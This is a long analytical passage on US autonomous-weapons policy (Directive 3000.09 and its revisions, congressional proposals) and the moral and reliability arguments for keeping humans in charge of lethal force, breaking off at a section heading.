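### What changed from 2012

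Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the original directive in November 2012. When the revision came out, the Pentagon's news service reported that the core was unchanged and attributed the update to advances in technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, had told Breaking Defense the previous year that the "fundamental approach in the directive remains sound".

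That is mostly right. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive appeared, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 text drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same. Under the 2012 text, the same three officials approved a weapon at both stages. The department later split its top purchasing job in two, and under the 2023 text each of the two new officials approves at one stage. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs also replaced the chairman. The 2023 text added the working group and a duty to follow the AI principles that the department had adopted in 2020.

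The changes to the exemptions matter more. In 2012, a supervised defensive weapon was exempt from the review if it protected a base or a crewed platform. The 2023 text extends the exemption to weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It also allows "networked" defence, in which the weapon may be some distance from what it protects. As armed forces buy more uncrewed craft, more defensive weapons will qualify.

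The 2012 text also required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform be designed so that, if it lost communications, it would not choose targets that no operator had selected. The revision dropped this rule. The change removes less protection than it appears to, because a drone built to pick new targets when jammed has an autonomous mode and so needs senior review anyway. But engineers must now work out from the definitions what to prevent, which the old rule stated directly.

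### Human judgment and human control

The directive requires designers to *allow* commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. Because this includes commanders, the person exercising judgment may be far from the weapon and may do so hours before it strikes. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, the U.S. government described "appropriate" as "a flexible term". It said the right level could vary between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of a single weapon.

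According to the same briefing, human judgment over the use of force means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, though it is often misread as manual control. Kelley Sayler, who writes the service's briefings on the subject, gives an example that Basumallik and colleagues repeat, in which a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously". On this reading, the officer who studied the valley might have exercised enough judgment.

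There is a good argument for a flexible standard, because any single level of human judgment would be too strict for some uses of force or too loose for others. Nobody could approve each shot of a ship's defensive gun in time, whereas a strike in a crowded city needs careful attention. But this doesn't explain why the Pentagon has never published which level it applies to which weapon. A few worked examples would reveal little to an enemy and would let outsiders see whether the standard excludes anything.

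In June 2026, a Defense Department official defended the policy to the news site NOTUS, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But the directive includes a procedure for approving weapons that can fire without a human command. The official's statement is true only if the loop includes the decision to switch the weapon on, a definition so broad that it would also cover a soldier burying a landmine.

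Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. It has no agreed definition either. Most versions require that the person using a weapon understand how it will behave, know enough about the place and time of the attack to foresee its effects, be able to intervene in time, and be accountable for the result.

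Much of this is already in the directive, which requires understandable controls, trained operators, and limits of time and area. The disagreement is about how closely a person must be connected to each strike. Under a standard of meaningful human control, the person must usually be able to affect the particular attack, which is hard if the drones are out of contact. Under the American standard, a weapon that cannot keep to its commander's limits may either request an operator's input or end the attack by itself. Supporters of meaningful human control also want a legal minimum that other states can invoke, while the Pentagon decides for itself what is appropriate.

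American officials have a point when they object to the word "control". No one can control a homing missile once it is in the air, yet few people think that makes it unlawful. The crew of the USS Vincennes had complete control over the missiles that destroyed an airliner, but their judgment failed. Even a sound judgment can become outdated, however. An officer who finds a valley free of civilians at noon may be wrong by half past one, and the power to call off the drones would let the officer act on a better judgment. "Meaningful" human control is no more precise than "appropriate" human judgment, and its supporters disagree about whether a sailor with three seconds to veto a shot has it. But the choice of words has practical consequences, because a swarm that no one is watching fails most versions of meaningful control and could pass the Pentagon's test.

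The directive comes closer to requiring human control in the AI principles it incorporates, which call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A swarm with no radio link would be hard to reconcile with that principle unless its onboard software could recognise its own mistakes and disengage.

### Did the policy delay anything?

In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called the directive in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons. They reasoned that by default it let the department develop and use such weapons only for non-lethal purposes, with an exception for defensive systems. But they objected that the policy would lapse within ten years unless the Pentagon renewed it, that senior officials could override it, and that its wording was loose. Christof Heyns took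 a similar view in his UN report a few weeks later.

Mark Gubrud, a physicist who campaigned against autonomous weapons, read the same text that September and came to the opposite conclusion. In "US killer robot policy: Full speed ahead", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he argued that the Pentagon had used the directive to tell developers it wanted autonomous weapons and to show them how to get one approved. Meanwhile, they could build semi-autonomous weapons, which need nearly all the same technology, without asking senior officials.

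The Pentagon's position is closer to Gubrud's reading. The Congressional Research Service states that, contrary to several news reports, American policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. This is correct on the text alone, because the directive has never ruled out a weapon that senior officials are willing to approve. Officials have said the country might be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors did.

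Human Rights Watch and Harvard could still have been right about the directive's effect. If the review is demanding enough, developers may never apply, and the approval requirement would then work like a moratorium. Checking this would require knowing how many weapons the services have submitted, how many officials approved or refused, and how many received a waiver, but no such count is public. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive to specific weapons. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

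A law for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to report comprehensively to the defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, so some members of Congress should know more than the public. Until somebody publishes the figures, the lack of known approvals proves little. It could mean that the review deterred developers, that they relabelled their weapons as semi-autonomous, or that officials approved weapons in secret.

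In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey that gives some indirect evidence about the standards reviewers are supposed to apply. It covered officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey does not show that any of them needed senior review. But in a senior review, the three officials are meant to verify plans for monitoring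 after fielding, among other things, and they cannot do so if the project's own staff do not know of any such plan.

### The revision that Trump ordered

President Trump signed the order on military AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), on June 5, 2026. It set the 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09, which fell on September 3, and requires a review every year after that. No new text was public by early December, although Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Pentagon staff were already working to a January 7 date for nominating the command's first head.

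A new version of the directive might exist that the public has not seen. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but it does not have to tell anyone else. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex.

The memorandum leaves open how the rules on weapons should change. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy", which weighs against a review that requires three signatures in each of two rounds. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in it. But the updated directive has to be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which requires AI to be "controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This requirement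 would be stricter than the 2023 directive if applied literally to a drone that searches out of radio contact. The drafters seem unlikely to have had such drones in mind, and "as needed" gives the Pentagon room to avoid the stricter reading.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. He argued that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an accident in an allied country might cost the United States its bases or its right to fly there. An enemy could therefore try to trigger an accident by tampering with hastily fielded weapons. DefenseScoop reported that Gallego wanted answers by June 26 and asked, among other things, whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

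Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon, was less worried about the update. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the central role of human judgment into law. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, expected any policy on AI to be out of date within six months, which supports annual reviews. But some weapons take longer than a year to develop, so if the rules were rewritten yearly, a programme could win approval under one set and come up for fielding under another.

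The Pentagon could also speed up approvals without changing the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." It could widen the exemptions again, let more junior officials sign, or make waivers easier to get. Readers of a new directive would learn more from its clauses on exemptions, approval, and waivers than from whether it kept the phrase.

### What Congress might write into law

Because the directive is department policy, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to change that in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) traces the provisions mainly to a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the draft. Liang links Congress's interest to unease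 about the administration's policies. In January Hegseth had ordered that companies supplying AI models must accept "any lawful use" of them. The Pentagon then took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

The draft would put the existing review into law, along with criteria for testing. It keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. AI would not be allowed to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear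 weapon.

The unwatched swarm would struggle to meet the requirements on that list. Requiring supervision and a means of intervening is much closer to meaningful human control than anything in the 2023 directive, even though the committee kept the Pentagon's phrase. The strength of the requirement would depend on the drafting. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), from which the committee took substantial portions, includes the power to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, but qualifies it with "when appropriate given system design". A contractor could argue that intervention is not appropriate for a drone designed to work without a radio link.

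The draft also bars lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes this phrase and treats it as essentially a ban. The draft would make it illegal to violate the standard, but it does not specify how much judgment is appropriate. It also does not address the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether the deputy secretary could still waive the review, and that may matter more in a war than the rest of the section.

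The House version is looser on weapons. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and terminate the use of force. But it is broader in scope, because it would extend the directive to decision-support systems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the Pentagon would need guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including software for planning operations, developing targets, matching weapons to them and recommending attacks.

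Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". American planners had used such software heavily in the war with Iran. Clark said a conventional planning staff has many specialists who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its recommendation. Scrutiny had grown after American forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school that their data listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were old. William Bender, a retired Air Force general and the service's former chief information officer, also wanted oversight by Congress, but he warned that it would be hard to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the software improved.

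Treating targeting software as a weapon would narrow the gap between the rules for software that recommends a target and the rules for software that fires at one. The software would have to meet the ordinary requirements of realistic testing, legal review, understandable controls and training. If a person approves each target, it still would not need approval from the three senior officials, because it would be at most part of a semi-autonomous weapon, and those are exempt from senior review. For a program that proposes hundreds of targets a day, the ordinary requirements may matter more than a single review by an under secretary before fielding.

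None of this was law by early December. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). A week earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, by 50 votes to 46. On December 3, Senate majority leader John Thune began the procedure for a large package that might include a compromise defence bill, with votes expected the following week (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). The two parties were still arguing over whether to cut off money for the war.

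If no bill passes before January 3, 2027, both versions expire. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would then write the next bill, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the Senate committee. Reed could bring the framework back, but the president could still veto it. By then, the Pentagon may have fielded weapons under a directive that few people outside the Pentagon have read.

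## Moral reasons: who decides and who answers for a killing

Soldiers, defence ministries and philosophers have given four main moral reasons for keeping people in charge of killing. They argue that someone must answer for each death, that being killed by a machine's choice offends human dignity, that killing calls for judgment or mercy that machines lack, and that soldiers who hand killing over to machines become worse at their profession. None of these reasons depends on how often machines would hit the wrong target. They justify different policies, because better machines or better rules would remove some of them but not others.

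### A general, a committee and a platoon leader

In July 2017, at the Senate hearing on General Paul Selva's nomination for a second term as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Senator Gary Peters said that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 barred machines from taking lethal action without a human operator in the loop. Selva said he expected a "raucous debate" within the department about that restriction and wanted to keep it. He argued that because Americans take their values to war and the law requires proportional and discriminate action, it was not reasonable to "put robots in charge of whether or not we take a human life" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of General Paul J. Selva*, 2017).

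The directive has never contained the restriction the two men discussed. Selva's claim about values holds however good the technology gets, but his warning against unleashing robots "that we do not know how to control" would no longer apply if engineers learned to control them. He wanted the military to keep studying the technology in the meantime, partly to find weaknesses in enemy systems.

*Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2017) reports that Selva had made a third point the year before, when he objected to technology that would absolve people of such decisions. Garamone (2017) quotes him calling this a "fairly bright line". That line has since become less clear. Human Rights Watch warned in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate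 levels of human judgment, although the published directive still contained it.

Unlike the United States, France has renounced what its government calls lethal autonomous weapons. In 2020 the armed forces minister asked the Defence Ethics Committee, an advisory body, for its view, and the committee responded with its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021). The opinion distinguishes between fully and partially autonomous weapons. A *fully autonomous* weapon can change its own rules of operation, including its rules for engaging targets, and can act without a commander first assessing the situation. A *partially autonomous* weapon remains under command. A commander assesses the situation and then assigns the weapon to identify, classify, intercept and engage targets within limits of time, space and conditions.

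The committee said France should refuse to use, make or export fully autonomous weapons. It argued that they would break the chain of command, give no assurance of lawful conduct, and contradict French soldiers' commitment to honour, dignity, controlled force and humanity. It added that giving a machine the task of opening fire might even cause an "identity crisis" in the armed forces. According to ActuIA, the ministry said it would study the opinion and condemned any wish to develop, use or export such weapons.

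The committee considered partially autonomous weapons acceptable if they came with safeguards such as training, emergency deactivation and a written record of who is responsible for what. This category includes many weapons that the Pentagon calls autonomous. A drone that searches a marked valley for two hours and kills anyone who fits its target profile seems to belong to it, as long as the drone cannot exceed those limits.

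The chain of command is a good reason for the committee's line, since a weapon that rewrites its orders is no longer under anyone's command. Honour and dignity are a poor reason for it, because in the valley, too, a machine fires on a person no soldier has looked at. The committee asserted that using partially autonomous weapons is not in itself contrary to military honour, but it did not explain why keeping a weapon within a boundary on a map makes its use compatible with honour. It also conceded that commanders might, in exceptional cases, accept a weapon that overrides its limits.

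Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, argued from experience. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

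Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that software might have caught the contradiction he missed, and that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean. In close combat on the ground, he wants machines to inform the decision but never make it. His story shows a person answering for a mistake within minutes, to someone entitled to an explanation. It does not show that a machine would have done worse. His own judgment failed even though he had good information, elite soldiers and full authority.

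### Someone must answer for a death

The best-known argument about responsibility comes from the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, run by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead. His argument runs as follows:

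1. An army can fight justly only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, nobody can justly answer for it.
3. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise as the least respect that an army owes its enemies. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, he argues, the army treats them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because nobody can prosecute a war crime without a suspect. Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. This is partly why he thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong.

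For the second premise, he considers three candidates for responsibility. The designers built a machine that was meant to act in ways they could not predict. The commander ordered the mission, but the order did not determine what the machine did. The machine cannot suffer, so it cannot be punished in a way that would satisfy the victims. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this last claim, arguing that a useful military robot would have to recognise human blame and respond to it. Such a robot might be easier to correct, but a change in its behaviour would not show a victim's family that anyone had answered for the death.

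Many soldiers reject the second premise for a simpler reason. They hold that the commander remains answerable. The aircraft Sparrow imagines has something like beliefs and values, while actual weapons compare sensor readings with a target profile. The French committee says that a weapon is a thing and cannot bear responsibility, and that there are always people behind the software. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole engagement instead of fixating on what an operator can do after switching the weapon on. On that view, the officer who chose the area, the time and the target profile answers for what follows.

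In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard argues that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. He thinks it is incoherent for critics to describe a machine that makes real decisions but cannot be responsible for them. In his view, if the machine really decides, it can be blamed, and if it does not, the decisions belong to the people who built and used it.

This is a strong objection, but answering for a launch is not quite the same as answering for a killing. Suppose an officer takes every reasonable precaution and a drone still kills a farmer. The officer has done nothing wrong, but a military could make a rule that whoever launches a drone answers for everything it does, as a ship's captain answers for a collision that happens while the captain is asleep. Sparrow would find it unjust to punish the officer for what nobody could foresee. But an officer can answer for a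 death without being punished. Ramos had committed no crime, and he answered for wounding two men because he could explain what he had seen and why he had given the order. The officer who launched the drone could explain the boundary and the profile, but perhaps not why the drone attacked this farmer.

How fully a killing can be explained depends on how predictable the weapon is and what records it keeps. The French committee worried about this even with the Phalanx gun. If one shot down a friendly aircraft, investigators would have to work out who chose to use it there, whether they knew the risk, and whether the designers had documented that risk. Human Rights Watch expects opaque software to make it hard to hold operators or developers to account. These problems of evidence are serious, but armies can reduce them by assigning responsibilities in advance and storing the data behind each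 strike.

It is not obvious that people do much better, either. Heller (2023), a law professor, doubts that soldiers' humanity is the safeguard critics take it for, and examines whether war requires human accountability at all. In a reply, Bo (2025) rejects the idea that there will always be gaps in accountability for mistakes in war, whether or not AI caused them. If Bo is right, past failures to hold soldiers accountable are a reason to fix military justice and do not excuse the use of autonomous weapons.

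Sparrow's argument therefore works well against a machine whose behavior nobody could predict, but it is much weaker against a drone with a narrow target profile, a small operating area and a named officer responsible for its use.

### The dignity of the person killed

A second argument applies even if a general stands ready to take the blame. The philosopher Peter Asaro and Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur who proposed the moratorium, both held that a machine should not have the power of life and death over people. Their objection concerns the victim, and it covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians:

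1. Killing people respects their dignity only if a human being has considered whether they should die.
2. An autonomous weapon kills people whom nobody has considered.
3. So the killing violates their dignity, even if the law of armed conflict permits it.

The usual reply is that soldiers have been killing people they never considered since they first had artillery. A gun crew that shells a wood knows nothing about the men in it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, gave a modern example in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider. A missile fired at an enemy radar finds its target with nobody controlling it, and the radar might be on the roof of a school. If it is wrong to kill people without considering them, then much of modern warfare is wrong, including much that critics of autonomous weapons accept.

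Defenders of the argument can accept some of this. Sparrow already condemned mines because nobody takes responsibility for who steps on them. But defenders can distinguish artillery from a searching drone. The gunners' commander has considered the wood and decided that the people in it are enemies. The drone selects people one by one, and it can pass over one man and kill the next without any human reviewing that selection.

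But it is odd to think that a weapon becomes worse when it can distinguish between people. A mine kills children and soldiers alike, and a mine that could spare children would be an improvement. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, three philosophers who oppose autonomous weapons, concede this. The first premise is too strong. A more plausible version is that human consideration matters and armies need a good reason to do without it.

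Sparrow (2016) came to a similar position in *Robots and Respect*, which recognises an ethical case for letting machines select targets, at least in specific settings. The paper traces the widespread feeling that robot killing is wrong to the respect that people owe one another even as enemies. It concludes that the theoretical foundations for this objection are weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, yet strong enough to support a prohibition. A prohibition is a strong conclusion to rest on foundations that the paper itself finds weaker than claimed. The argument also gives no reason to hold back weapons that attack only missiles or empty vehicles, because these have no dignity.

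### Judgment and mercy

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser offer two separate arguments of their own. The first is that a computer will sometimes get a moral decision wrong where a sensible person would not, because computers work by rules and moral judgment cannot be written down as a set of rules. The second is that killing someone is justified only if the killer acts for the right reasons, and a machine does not act for reasons at all. Even a machine that always shot the right people would be like a soldier who did so but felt nothing about it, and most armies would not want to recruit such soldiers.

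The argument about mistakes is weaker than it was, because software that learns from examples does not need anybody to write down the rules, and people learn to judge in roughly the same way. Ramos gives a version that still applies to such software. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers interpret the scene by inferring what the child intends. Ramos says that software only compares patterns and produces probabilities, and that more data will not turn this into judgment.

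Software may lack human judgment, but an army could show both soldiers and software a few thousand ambiguous scenes and count the errors. If the software made fewer, it would be hard to say what practical use the missing judgment had. The French committee describes someone with an adult's build and a childlike face who is pointing a weapon, and remarks that even soldiers do not resolve such a case the same way every time. The committee meant to show how hard the programming would be, but its example also shows that human judgment is a less steady standard than its defenders suggest.

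Better software would not answer the argument about motives, but Robillard's objection applies here too. If a drone is a tool like a bullet, its motives are irrelevant, and the reasons that matter are those of the person who used it. Purves and his colleagues could answer that a person who fires a bullet has reasons for killing a particular target, whereas an officer who launches a searching drone has reasons only for killing targets of that type. That answer is fair, but it brings back the claim about dignity, which faces the same objection about artillery.

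Mercy is different from accuracy. The law allows soldiers to shoot a sleeping enemy, but some choose not to. An engineer could program a drone not to attack anyone lying still, which would have a merciful effect. But someone would have to think of that rule beforehand, while a soldier can make an exception that nobody foresaw.

Soldiers can also kill out of fear, exhaustion or revenge, and Heller argues that critics compare machines with an idealised human being who is rarely found on a battlefield. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz answer that detachment has also led to terrible violence, and that systematic killing was a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. But human beings carried out all of these. A system can suppress mercy in the people who work for it, so having people present does not guarantee that anyone will show mercy.

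### What delegation does to soldiers

The last argument is about the effect on the military itself. Armies restrain their members partly through a professional conscience, which officers develop by making hard decisions and living with them. If machines take over those decisions, officers will practise judgment less and feel less responsible for the results. An army could then become morally worse over the years even if no machine strike was wrong.

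Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers the most pressing ethical risk of military AI to be that commanders will use machines as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility, not that machines will acquire moral standing. Zampaglione and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe a "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of their actions. The French committee feared that soldiers who feel less in control would become detached from the act of firing. It also feared that political leaders would be tempted to use autonomous weapons where they were not fully justified, because no soldiers' lives were at risk.

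The weak point is the prediction that delegating must have this effect. Gunners, bomber crews and drone pilots all kill at a distance, and their services still teach them responsibility. Philosophy students at West Point, the US Army's academy, are now testing training software for officers who will command autonomous weapons. Users assign tasks to weapons and soldiers in a tactical game, then reflect on their choices. According to DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), the cadets who helped design it wanted commanders to show understanding, appreciation, choice and reasoning, and the program gives each decision an "ethical score". It is slightly worrying to have a computer score the ethics of officers who are being taught not to leave moral judgment to one, but the software does suggest that the army has noticed the problem. Deptula, a retired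 US Air Force general, goes further in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He thinks that experienced operators with these weapons could make the use of force more ethical, and that a ban would be counterproductive.

A rival view of an officer's duty is that commanders must not waste their soldiers' lives. Ukraine's leaders have concluded that they should use machines to get people out of danger. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to seventy percent of its drone operators in a week, and that evacuating the wounded takes one to three days. In late 2025, armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days.

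These facts strongly support taking soldiers off the front line, but they are weaker support for autonomous weapons, since people operated those robots remotely from safe places. The duty to protect soldiers favours autonomy only where remote control fails, for example because of jamming or a shortage of operators. Ukraine faces both, and its defence minister's final aim is full autonomy for drones.

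The argument about the profession also applies to human-machine teaming, which many militaries present as the responsible alternative to autonomous weapons. *Conscientious Centaurs* examines people who fight in teams with machines and become "enmeshed" with them. They may suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong.

### Two civilians or four

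Leaving aside whether such a machine can exist, suppose an army has one that wrongly kills two civilians in every hundred strikes, while soldiers on the same missions wrongly kill four. Over a thousand strikes, the army would kill twenty civilians with the machine and forty without it. Anyone who still objects to the machine has to explain why the army should use soldiers when twenty more civilians would die.

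Why the soldiers killed the wrong people matters to Sparrow's argument. If three of their four wrongful killings are honest mistakes and the fourth is reckless, one soldier deserves blame. The machine wrongly kills only two people but, in Sparrow's view, nobody deserves blame for their deaths. It seems perverse to prefer four deaths to two just to have someone to punish. Punishment deters, but the soldiers' rate of four already includes any deterrent effect. The soldiers can still explain each honest mistake. Relatives have a real interest in those explanations, though few would think them worth two more deaths.

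The dignity argument looks even weaker from civilians' point of view. Villagers who do not know where the next strike will fall would surely choose the machine, and it would be strange to tell them that soldiers will double their risk out of respect for their dignity. But the figures cover only civilians, so an enemy soldier gains nothing from the machine's better record and loses the chance that a human being will hesitate. The dignity argument is strongest when made on behalf of the people whom the law allows armies to kill, although campaigners more often emphasize civilians.

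The claim that machines make moral mistakes loses most of its force here, because the example assumes that this machine makes fewer than soldiers do. It keeps some force because the count of civilian deaths leaves out wounded soldiers, soldiers trying to surrender and anyone a person might have spared. The example doesn't weaken the claim about motives, but Purves and his colleagues never treated that claim as absolute. They allow that a machine could be so much better than soldiers that an army should use it even though it doesn't act for reasons. Halving civilian deaths could well be a large enough improvement.

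Only the argument about the profession can challenge the arithmetic. The machine kills fewer civilians per strike, but an army that risks no soldiers may strike more often. If it carries out more than twice as many strikes, it will kill more civilians in total. At two deaths per hundred strikes, three thousand machine strikes kill sixty civilians, while a thousand strikes by soldiers, at four deaths per hundred, kill forty. The extra strikes might be justified, for instance if they shorten the war, but a comparison of error rates cannot show that. A government that quotes the rates should also publish the number of strikes.

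### Waiting or banning

A government that postpones a weapon should be able to say what it is waiting for. It can wait for better tests if its reason is that the weapon is unreliable. But if it believes no machine should ever choose whom to kill, no test result will resolve that objection, and it should ask for a ban.

Better engineering alone will not answer Sparrow's argument and may strengthen it, because the actions of a more independent machine are harder to trace to anyone's decision. For predictable weapons, a state could answer it by naming the officer responsible for each launch, requiring records and compensating victims' families. The argument supports waiting until those rules exist, and a government that gives accountability as its reason for waiting should be drafting them. For a machine that really formed its own aims, the argument supports a ban that would last unless such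 machines could themselves be responsible. Sparrow thought that requiring human approval would solve the problem only in the short to medium term, because the pressures that lead armies to buy robots also push them to drop the approval.

Better engineering would not answer the dignity argument, because even a perfect machine would kill people whom nobody had considered. Those who accept the argument should want a permanent ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but they need not object to a gun that shoots down missiles. Directive 3000.09 does not fit this view, since it lets officials approve a weapon that targets people. The French position does not fit it either, because although France has permanently given up one class of weapon, its committee would allow a weapon under command to engage people within set limits.

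The argument about mistakes justifies a delay until machines make fewer of them. The argument about motives will always apply, but other considerations can outweigh it, so it can support a delay without requiring a permanent ban. Because of this second argument, being slightly better than soldiers is not enough, and an army should switch to machines only once they outperform soldiers by enough to outweigh the objection about motives.

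Someone who finds the dignity argument plausible but is not sure of it might also reasonably want a pause, especially if weapons are hard to give up once armies depend on them. Such a pause should end when people have settled the moral question or agreed on how to act without settling it. A successful weapons trial would not be a reason to end it.

The argument about the profession depends on whether commanding autonomous weapons weakens officers' judgment. An army could test this by comparing officers who command such weapons with officers who do not, and training could help counter any decline. The risk is a reason to move slowly and keep people in practice, though a skill that a generation of officers never learned may be hard to rebuild. The same worry applies to an officer who approves a list of targets drawn up by software, possibly without much thought. A military that delays autonomous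 weapons for this reason cannot consistently rush decision-support systems into its headquarters.

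## Reasons from reliability and the law of armed conflict

A military can also postpone autonomous weapons because they do not work well enough yet. They might attack the wrong things, or attack lawful targets when the harm to civilians would be excessive. This reason no longer applies if the weapons improve enough. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) makes that point against bans based on the current state of technology. A government that waits for this reason therefore needs a way to find out when the weapons have become reliable, but the worst failures tend to occur in conditions that nobody tested.

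### How a target recogniser fails

A target recogniser is software that determines whether a sensor reading shows a target. Older recognisers compare the reading with measurements that engineers chose, such as a tank's height. Newer ones learn from examples. Engineers label thousands of images "tank" or "not tank" and adjust the software until its output matches the labels. The software then scores each new image, and the weapon treats anything above a set score as a target.

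The software learns whatever separates the two sets of images, even if it has nothing to do with tanks. If most of the tank pictures came from a desert and the pictures without tanks came from farmland, sand will raise the score. The software will then do well on test images from the same collection and badly on a tank in a wheat field. Snow, smoke or a different camera can also make it perform badly.

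In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental image-recognition program trained on images of a single missile seen at an angle. When engineers tested it on several missiles seen from almost overhead, it was right about a quarter of the time but estimated its accuracy at about 90 percent, according to Defense One. The overconfidence is more dangerous than the errors, because a drone whose software reported low confidence could hold its fire or ask an operator.

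Software that follows preset rules can fail too. In 2003, the crew of an American Patriot air-defence system shot down a US Navy aircraft over Iraq after the system classified it as a ballistic missile. The aircraft had met the criteria in the system's software.

An enemy can also cause failures deliberately. Armies have long used decoys such as inflatable tanks, which fool people as well as machines, but software trained on examples to recognise targets can also react to patterns that mean nothing to a person. Researchers at MIT made a plastic turtle with a surface pattern that led an image classifier to label it a rifle from almost any angle. An enemy could use similar patterns to hide its tanks, or to make a bus look like a tank so that the attacker kills civilians and takes the blame. An enemy that recovers a crashed drone may get a copy of its software, which would make it easier to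 find a pattern that works.

### The same mistake a thousand times

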